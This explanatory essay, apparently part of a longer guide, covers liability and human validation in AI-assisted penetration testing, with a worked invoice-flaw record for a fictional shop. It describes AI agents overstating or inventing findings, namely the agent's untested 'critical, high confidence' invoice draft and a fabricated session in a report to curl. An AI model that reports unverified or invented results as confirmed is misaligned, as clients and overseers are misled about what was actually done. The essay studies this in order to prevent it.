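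A wrong result does not automatically make the firm liable. In English law, for example, a business supplying a service must use reasonable care and skill, but it does not guarantee a perfect result unless the contract says so. A tester who repeated the attack from a clean login and kept the server's responses could show that she had been careful, even if an unusual server had misled her. She would have a much weaker defence if she had only read the agent's summary.

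The shop's own conduct also affects who should pay. If the report labelled the payment-server flaw as unconfirmed, the shop should probably have called the tester before closing for a day. If the report said a person had confirmed the flaw and advised immediate action, closing was reasonable. In the invoice case, the shop would have to show that a competent tester would have found the flaw in the agreed time, and that the shop would have repaired it before the theft. This would be difficult if the shop had ignored serious findings from the previous year's test.

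### Liability caps, disclaimers and insurance

Testing contracts usually limit what the firm has to pay. A liability cap sets a maximum, often the fee or a multiple of it, and another clause may exclude certain losses, such as lost profits. Disclaimers typically state that a test covers only the agreed scope and dates and cannot find every weakness. Such a disclaimer is reasonable because nobody can promise to find every flaw in a week or two, but it does not justify reporting a flaw that never existed.

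Suppose the shop paid £12,000 for its test under a contract that caps liability at the fee and excludes lost profits. The day's closure costs £40,000 in profit and £3,000 in contractors' bills. Even if the firm admits carelessness, the shop can recover at most £3,000. If the invoice theft costs £250,000 in investigation, legal advice and letters to customers, the shop can recover at most £12,000, less than 5% of its loss.

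A low cap on liability can be fair, because a firm that charges £12,000 could not stay in business if every test might cost it millions. A client with more at stake can negotiate a higher cap for a higher fee. English courts can strike out a limit in a firm's standard terms if it is unreasonable. In Australia, members of some professions can limit their liability through an approved scheme, and the footer of Deloitte's letter of apology refers to one.

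Courts are much less willing to let a firm limit its liability for fraud. This may be one reason Affinity alleged fraud as well as breach of contract, though Trustwave called the fraud allegations "nothing more than dressed-up breach of contract claims". The wording of a sign-off on AI-assisted testing therefore matters. If a firm writes "a qualified tester reproduced every finding" knowing that nobody did, it has lied about its own work, whereas reporting a false finding in good faith is a mistake.

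Testing firms usually carry professional indemnity insurance, known in the US as errors and omissions insurance, which covers claims over faulty work. A large policy does not raise the cap, so if the firm owes only £12,000, its insurer pays no more than that. The policy must normally be in force when the client makes the claim, which may be long after the test. The shop should ask the firm to keep its cover for several years and check that the policy covers work by AI agents.

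Even when a client's insurance covers a breach, the insurer may sue the security provider. Euronet, a payments company, paid out about $6 million after a breach. Its insurer covered the loss, then sued Trustwave in Euronet's place, alleging faulty security services. According to a case summary on JD Supra, a Delaware judge in 2016 found no legal basis for the claims that Trustwave had given an "implied warranty of accuracy" and dismissed them. A client who wants a promise of accuracy should therefore get it in writing.

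### Whose name belongs on a finding

A practical reason to name a human validator for each finding is that the shop's developers will know whom to ask if they cannot reproduce the payment-server attack. A tester who knows that her name will appear beside a finding also has a reason to check it properly. The firm can notice if one person's findings are wrong unusually often, and can assign each finding to someone who understands that kind of flaw.

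Putting a name beside each finding leaves no one named as responsible for flaws the report misses. A single signatory for the whole test, as CHECK requires, can answer for the choice of accounts and for what the team left untested, but may not have personally checked a particular finding.

Others would hold only the firm responsible. The firm chooses the tools, sets the deadlines and has the insurance, and it remains after an employee leaves. Deloitte had to answer for its report regardless of which employee formatted the citations. However, if only the firm's name is on the report, each employee may assume that somebody else has checked the finding.

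These proposals are compatible because they assign different responsibilities. A validator can answer for the checks she made, a signatory for the conduct of the test, and the firm for the quality of the whole service and any compensation. An employee should not normally have to pay for a client's losses personally just because the report names her.

### The moral crumple zone

Naming individuals can also protect the wrong people. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how people blame the nearest human operator when an automated system fails, even if that person had little control over it. Elish argues that the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

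One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot switched off, so the pilots suddenly had to take over in confusing conditions. They made serious errors, but Elish argues that accounts of the crash focused too much on those errors and too little on how automation had changed the pilots' job.

A human validator could easily end up in the same position. Suppose a firm gives a tester three and a half hours to approve 40 agent-written findings, about five minutes each. She did not choose the agent or the deadline. If she approves the false payment-server finding, the firm can tell the shop that a qualified person verified it and then discipline her. The experiments on automation bias suggest that even an experienced reviewer would make such mistakes, so the firm should have expected them.

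Elish's argument applies less well to the Deloitte partner. The partner in charge of a project can normally decide how staff use AI and how they check the results, so holding the partner responsible for a failed review is not obviously unfair. A junior employee told to format hundreds of citations the night before the deadline would be a much clearer example of a moral crumple zone.

The best reply to Elish is that a name is fair if the person has real control over the check. She needs four things:

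- **Competence:** she understands this kind of flaw and the system well enough to notice a wrong explanation.
- **Time:** she can repeat the attack, which may take an hour for a complicated finding.
- **Access to evidence:** she has the test accounts and the target's unedited responses, as well as the agent's summary.
- **Power to reject:** she can remove a finding or mark it unconfirmed without a manager overruling her to meet a deadline.

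A client can ask for evidence of these conditions, such as how many findings the firm's validators rejected last year and how long they spent on each. If they approved 2,000 in a row, either the agent was extraordinarily good or the validators had no real power to reject anything. Deliberately adding false findings to the queue would help to tell which. A firm that cannot meet the conditions should put its own name on the finding and state that no person validated it.

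These conditions address most of Elish's objection to naming validators, but even a validator with plenty of time cannot control which parts of an application the agent did not examine. She should therefore sign only for the findings she checked and for a description of what she did.

### What UKAS asks of organisations that use AI

The UK Accreditation Service (UKAS) accredits laboratories, inspectors and certification bodies. Its bulletin *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies in accredited conformity assessment* (2025) places much of the responsibility above the individual reviewer. It recommends that an organisation make somebody responsible for deciding whether an AI system is fit for purpose and authorising its use. If a testing firm did this, the tester who approved the false payment-server finding would not be the only person answering for it. The shop could also ask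 who had approved the agent and on what evidence.

UKAS also expects organisations to manage the risk of relying too much on AI, to make sure staff can recognise unexpected outputs, and to record results in a way that reveals trends. If a system's output becomes questionable, they should take it out of service and consider whether it has affected earlier work. Where necessary, they should tell clients and recall that work. For example, a testing firm that learns its agent mistakes failed logins for successful ones would need to check its reports for other clients as well as correct the one where it found the error, because the agent may have made the same mistake in them.

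Clients should also have a way to complain about AI output they believe is wrong, and someone with no previous involvement should make or approve the decision on the complaint. In the shop's case, the tester who had approved the finding could supply evidence but could not rule on the complaint.

The bulletin applies only to organisations that UKAS accredits or that have applied for accreditation, and many penetration testing firms fall into neither group. UKAS states that it does not intend to create new requirements, and most of the advice uses the word "should". The advice does not include naming a person responsible for each result. A testing firm could still adopt the bulletin's rule about recalling earlier work. That rule does not appear in the CHECK Standard or in CREST's public summaries of its AI requirements.

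## One finding written up in full

A testing firm can recall earlier work only if its records show how it reached each result. The example below shows such a record for the invoice flaw in the invented online shop. Its people, software, dates and numbers are also fictional.

### The agent's draft

The agent logged in as a customer, opened its own invoice, number 1041, and wrote:

> **Critical: attackers can read all customer invoices.** Invoice URLs contain sequential numbers. An attacker can change 1041 to 1042 and get the name, address and payment details of every customer. Evidence: the server returned "200 OK" for invoice 1041. CVSS 9.1. Confidence: high.

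The draft may well be right, but the agent never requested invoice 1042. Its only evidence is that a customer could open his own invoice, which is how the page should work. Sequential numbers aren't evidence of a flaw, because secure shops use them too, and British tax rules require them on full VAT invoices. The server might refuse every request that doesn't come from the invoice's owner. Kaplan's list of common AI false positives includes reporting an IDOR on the basis of sequential numbers without testing who can see what.

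The score of 9.1 is no better supported, because the agent assumed without testing that an attacker needs no account and can alter invoices as well as read them.

### Two accounts and six requests

Ruth Calder, the firm's human validator, first checks the scope document, which permits tests of the invoice page on the live site. She also has to find out who may read an invoice. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2015), written for businesses that handle payment cards, recommends giving testers documentation so that they can tell whether a result is expected. The shop's product manager confirms by email that colleagues with a business account share invoices, but only the account holder may read a personal account's invoices.

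Calder opens two personal accounts, A and B, and uses a separate browser profile for each. She places one order from A and two from B under invented names and addresses. She puts a different random string in each order's delivery note, which the shop prints on the invoice, so she can recognise each invoice. Real customers place orders in the meantime, so her invoice numbers are not consecutive. A's invoice is 20871, and B's are 20874 and 20880. Calder never requests the invoices in between, because they belong to real people.

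| Time (UTC), 9 November 2026 | Invoice requested | Logged in as | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | 20874 (B's) | B, session B1 | 200, with B's first string |
| 14:05 | 20871 (A's) | A, session A1 | 200, with A's string |
| 14:06 | 20874 (B's) | A, session A1 | 200, with B's first string |
| 14:09 | 20874 (B's) | Nobody | 302, redirect to the login page |
| 14:10 | 99999999 (unused) | A, session A1 | 404, not found |
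| 14:31 | 20880 (B's) | A, session A2 | 200, with B's second string |

The permitted requests at 14:02 and 14:05 show that the page works and that each browser is logged in to the right account. At 14:06 Calder tries the forbidden request, and the server sends A an invoice that belongs to B.

She then runs control tests, which are requests designed to rule out innocent explanations. At 14:09 she requests the invoice without logging in, and the server does not send it, so the invoice is not public. At 14:10 she requests a different number and does not get the same page, so the server is not sending one page for every number. Calder also checks that A and B do not belong to the same business account and that nobody has created a link to share the invoice.

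At 14:31 she repeats the test, logging in as A on another computer and requesting an invoice that B has never opened. This rules out the possibility that a cache, a store of recently viewed pages, gave A a copy of the page B opened at 14:02. That would also be a security flaw, but the developers would have to fix it somewhere else.

Calder stops there. Reading a thousand real invoices would strengthen the evidence slightly and expose a thousand customers' addresses to her.

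### The finished entry

The six requests form part of the entry, and the rest looks like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference and status | INV-07, version 1.3. Confirmed, since repaired |
| Exact claim | A logged-in customer can read an invoice from another customer's personal account by changing the number in the web address |
| Component and version | Invoice page of the live shop, build 4.18.2 |
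| Preconditions | A free customer account and the number of another customer's invoice |
| Steps | Open accounts A and B. Place an order from B and note the invoice number. Log in as A and request that number |
| Main request and response | 14:06 UTC: `GET /invoices/20874`, cookie [session A1]. Response: 200 OK, with B's test name, test address and random string |
| Control tests | Server refused a visitor without a login and found no invoice for an unused number. No link between the accounts and no sharing link |
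| Demonstrated effect | A read two of B's invoices, including name, delivery address and goods |
| Inferred effect | A could probably read the invoices of all personal accounts, since the numbers are easy to guess. Calder did not test this |
| Severity | High. CVSS 3.1 base score 6.5 (medium), raised because anyone can open an account and invoices show home addresses |
| Limits | No test of business accounts or the mobile app |
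| Repair | Before sending an invoice, the server should check that it belongs to the logged-in customer. Developers should look for the same omission in PDF downloads and order pages |
| Retest result | Passed on 20 November 2026, build 4.18.4. An earlier pass was wrong (see version history) |
| Model's part | Agent running on Example-4, release of 1 October 2026, identified the page and wrote a first draft. Calder replaced the draft's evidence and severity rating |
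| Automated checks | At 14:40 a script repeated the 14:06 request and found B's string. It cannot tell whether A was entitled to the invoice |
| Stored evidence | Encrypted file INV-07-a, with its fingerprint. Calder and the firm's quality manager have access |
| Human validator | Ruth Calder, senior web application tester |
| What she did | Confirmed the scope and the shop's access rule, made all six requests herself and set the severity |
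| Date of validation | 9 November 2026 |

The CVSS score depends partly on the inferred effect. A score of 6.5 assumes that an attacker can read most of the shop's invoices. If the flaw exposed only a few, the base score would be 4.3. The PCI guidance recommends that a report give traceable reasons whenever testers change a standard score, so that a reader who knows the system better can dispute them.

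### What each field can catch

Stating the exact claim limits what the evidence has to support. The agent's draft, for example, mentioned payment details, but neither of B's invoices contained any. Separating the demonstrated effects from the inferred ones prevents a similar exaggeration, because readers can't mistake two test invoices for every customer's records.

Stating the version helps a developer who cannot reproduce the flaw, since she may be running a newer build. Listing the preconditions can show that there is no flaw. If only an administrator could make the request, for example, the shop would have nothing to fix. Listing them would also have ruled out the GitHub workflow that Bajaj and colleagues' agents reported.

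The shop can check the request times against its own server log, which should show account A requesting invoice 20874 at 14:06. A fabricated session, like the one in the HTTP/3 report to curl, would leave no such entry. If the log is no longer available, the developers can still follow the steps to repeat the attack.

The permitted cases and control tests can reveal a false finding caused by a wrong login, a public page or an error page that looks like success. The shop could use the severity reasons to challenge the rating if its invoices showed only a postcode. The limits include the untested mobile app, which may have the same flaw. The repair field mentions downloads and order pages because, according to the PCI guidance, a weakness in one place often recurs elsewhere. It also includes an explanation of what protection is missing. If developers only replaced the sequential numbers with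 random ones, invoice numbers would be harder to guess, but anyone who obtained one could still open the invoice.

If the firm later learns that Example-4 often misreads redirects, it can use the field that records the model's part to find other reports that need checking. The field on automated checks helps readers judge how much weight to give a second tool's agreement. In *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, which the US standards agency NIST published as SP 800-115, Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008) warn that a second tool may produce the same false positives as the first. They consider manual examination more accurate but slower.

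The last three fields make a superficial review easier to notice. "Made all six requests herself" is more specific than "reviewed", and it is false if she did not make them. The dates also help, because if Calder appears to have validated 40 findings in one afternoon, the shop should ask how.

### Redaction and stored evidence

An unredacted request would contain A's session cookie, the secret value that keeps a customer logged in. Anyone who copied it from the report might be able to use A's account until the session ended. But if Calder blacked out every cookie, a reader could not tell whether she had sent the 14:06 request from B's account by mistake. She therefore replaces each cookie with a label. The labels show that A1 and A2 were separate logins and that neither was B1.

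She can print B's name and address because she invented them. She would have to mask those details on a real customer's invoice. OWASP's *Reporting*, a chapter of a free web testing guide, recommends masking passwords, personal information and card details. In a CHECK report, she would have to leave such data out. Calder should delete any masked text from the file, because a black box drawn over it in a PDF may leave the words available to copy.

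The original responses go into an encrypted file. The file's fingerprint, a short value computed from its contents, changes if anybody alters them. A matching fingerprint shows that the file hasn't changed since Calder stored it, but not that she recorded the test honestly. Kaplan also asks for a chain of custody, a record of who has held the evidence.

Scarfone and colleagues recommend an activity log with the date and time, the assessor's name, the testing and target machines, the tool, the command and any comments. They note that keystroke loggers miss mouse clicks. For a web application, a recording of the requests and responses would be more useful, and most testing tools can produce one automatically.

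Suppose the agent had opened invoice 1042, which belongs to a real customer. The PCI guidance tells testers who encounter card data to notify the client immediately and to document exactly what they accessed and how. The same rule makes sense for home addresses. UK law gives an organisation 72 hours to report a personal data breach that puts people at risk, so the tester should tell the shop immediately rather than leave it for a report three weeks later.

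### Confirmed, partly confirmed and unconfirmed

Sims recommends a sharp line between leads, which are worth investigating, and validated findings, which somebody has tested and proven. Many findings fall between the two because a tester has demonstrated only part of the claim. Three labels would cover them:

| Label | Meaning | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Somebody demonstrated the claim on the named version, and control tests ruled out the likely innocent explanations | A reads B's invoice on the live site |
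| Partly confirmed | Somebody demonstrated part of the claim, and the entry identifies the rest as inference | A reads B's invoice on a test copy, but nobody has tried the live site |
| Unconfirmed | Nobody has demonstrated the claim, and the entry gives the grounds for suspicion and a test that would settle it | Invoice numbers run in sequence |

A label describes the evidence for a finding, not its severity, so an unconfirmed finding can still be urgent. An automated validator can justify the label "confirmed" if a competent person has established that it tests the whole claim, but Calder's script would not qualify on its own.

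Unconfirmed findings should go in a separate list and not count toward the report's total. Otherwise a firm could make a report with few confirmed findings look impressive by adding guesses.

### A flaw too dangerous to exploit

The agent also claims that one malformed request can crash the shop's payment service. Trying this on the live site could stop all sales, so Calder writes the following entry:

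> **PAY-03. Partly confirmed.** A malformed request crashes payment service version 2.6.1. On 10 November, Calder crashed a test copy in all three attempts. Normal requests worked before each attempt. The shop's administrator confirmed from the installed software that the live service runs the same version. Nobody sent the request to the live service, because a crash would stop sales. A filter in front of the live service, which the test copy lacks, may block the request. The provisional severity is high. Adding the filter to the test copy and repeating the attack would settle the claim.

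Scarfone and colleagues suggest reducing the risk by testing duplicates of live systems or testing outside working hours. A duplicate is good evidence only as far as it matches the original, so the entry has to mention the filter.

If the shop had no test copy, Calder could still compare the version with published flaws, as the CHECK Standard allows, but the finding would then be unconfirmed. Kaplan's company applies a stricter rule, under which no finding counts as real without a verifiable change, such as access to data. That rule keeps out many invented flaws, but it could leave the shop without a warning about its payment service. The PCI guidance recommends reporting weaknesses that testers had valid reasons not to exploit. If the finding is labelled as unconfirmed, the shop gets the warning and learns how strong the evidence is.

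### A retest that contradicts the entry

The shop's developers release a repair on 16 November, and the testing firm's script reports that the attack now fails. Two days later Calder repeats the test by hand and succeeds in reading B's invoice. She corrects the entry and keeps the mistake visible:

| Version | Date | Change | Author |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 November | First entry. Status: confirmed | R. Calder |
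| 1.1 | 16 November | Build 4.18.3 passed an automated retest. Status: repaired | D. Marsh |
| 1.2 | 18 November | **Correction: the pass in version 1.1 was wrong.** The script's login had expired, so the server refused it for that reason. With a valid login, A can still read invoice 20874. Status: confirmed, not repaired | R. Calder |
| 1.3 | 20 November | Build 4.18.4 refused A both of B's invoices. A and B could still open their own. Status: confirmed, since repaired | R. Calder |

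The script had left out the permitted case, a request for A's own invoice. If it had made that request first, the server would have refused it too, and Marsh would have noticed the expired login. Scarfone and colleagues say that testers can verify a repair only by repeating the original test exactly. They also describe a cheaper option, in which the responsible staff sign a list of the repairs they made, but warn that it carries risks.

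Testers are supposed to remove anything they add to a client's system, but Calder needs the same accounts for the retest. The shop and the firm should therefore agree to keep A and B until the retest and delete them afterwards.

A retest might also show that the original finding was false, for example if Calder had missed that A and B belonged to the same business account. She should then change the status to "withdrawn", explain the mistake and tell the shop which repairs it can undo. If she deleted the entry instead, the developers would have a code change that nobody could explain, and the firm would have no record to use when looking for the same mistake in other reports.

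### What OWASP, NIST and PCI ask for

A "yes" in the table means that a guide recommends the field, since none of the three guides makes any of these fields compulsory. OWASP's chapter describes its contents as suggestions, not strict rules. NIST wrote its guide for US federal agencies, and others may use it voluntarily. The PCI guidance offers suggested outlines and does not add to PCI DSS, the card industry's binding standard.

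| Field | OWASP | Scarfone and colleagues (NIST) | PCI Security Standards Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description and repair | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Affected system | Not listed separately | In the activity log | Yes |
| Access an attacker needs | Yes | No | Not listed separately |
| Steps to repeat the attack | Yes | Commands in the activity log | Yes |
| Time of each request | No | In the activity log | No |
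| Severity with reasons | Yes | Mentions CVSS | Yes |
| Limits | For the whole report | No | For the whole report |
| Retest result | Yes | Yes | Yes, in a follow-up report |
| Version history | For the whole report | No | No |
| Who did the work | List of the team | Name beside each logged command | Testers' contact details and qualifications |

Calder's entry adds several fields that none of the guides lists for individual findings: the exact software version, control tests, separate demonstrated and inferred effects, a status label, the model's role, and the human validator and what she did. These additions are not entirely new, since Sims asks for demonstrated impact and Kaplan for reproduction from a clean state. Scarfone and colleagues come closest to naming a validator, but their log records the person who typed a command, and someone else may have judged the result.

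The guides' age explains some of the gaps. The NIST guide dates from 2008. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2017) lists its changes from the 2015 edition, and none concerns reporting. In mid-2025, the latest stable release of OWASP's *Web Security Testing Guide* was still version 4.2, with 5.0 in preparation.

The PCI Security Standards Council's separate guidance on AI, *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments* (2025), is for assessors who judge whether a business complies with the Council's standards. It stresses that people must validate AI output and make the final compliance decisions. The Council's announcement, *New Guidance Integrating Artificial Intelligence into PCI Assessments*, adds that human assessors remain responsible for all findings. The same principle would suit penetration tests, though it would not specify what Calder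 should write in her entry.

Some organisations make parts of the voluntary guidance mandatory. The University of South Carolina's *Penetration Testing Standard*, which follows the NIST guide's testing process, requires the tested department to correct every exploitable weakness and request a retest. A client can do the same by listing in the contract the fields it wants in the report.

### Time, secrecy and names

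Calder might spend 25 minutes on the scope, the accounts and the orders, 30 on the requests and 20 on the entry. At an assumed £50 an hour, those 75 minutes would cost about £63. Forty findings at the same rate would take 50 hours, which is more time than is available in many small tests.

Software can reduce this work considerably by copying the times, requests, build number and model version from the log. Calder can also reuse accounts A and B for other findings. For minor findings, the firm could use a short form with the claim, component, steps, status and validator's name. I would keep the control tests for anything rated high or critical, because a mistake there harms the client most.

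A good entry also contains the steps someone would need to steal invoices. OWASP advises encrypting the report so that only the intended recipient can open it, and Scarfone and colleagues recommend limiting access to people who need it for their work. The shop's directors and business customers could receive a summary without the steps. Calder should also avoid pasting the entry into a public chatbot to improve the wording. A firm can keep its prompts secret for commercial reasons, because the shop needs to know which model contributed and what it did, but not how the firm instructed it.

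The firm and the shop should agree before the test how long to keep the evidence. The PCI guidance recommends that testers keep it for a period and provide it on request. The University of South Carolina keeps final reports and repair results for three years. Keeping Calder's test data for three years does little harm because she invented the customers, but real invoices would be a risk for as long as they were kept.

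Calder's name is personal data too. Auditors, insurers and, after a dispute, a court may see her entry, and an attacker could use it to write her a convincing fake email. The shop's developers need only her name and role, and the report can give a shared work address instead of her direct contact details. In copies for outsiders, the firm could replace her name with a staff number and keep the matching name in its own records. It should tell her in advance who will see her name and whether it keeps a count of her mistakes. If she leaves, the firm should keep her name on the work she checked and give the shop a new contact.
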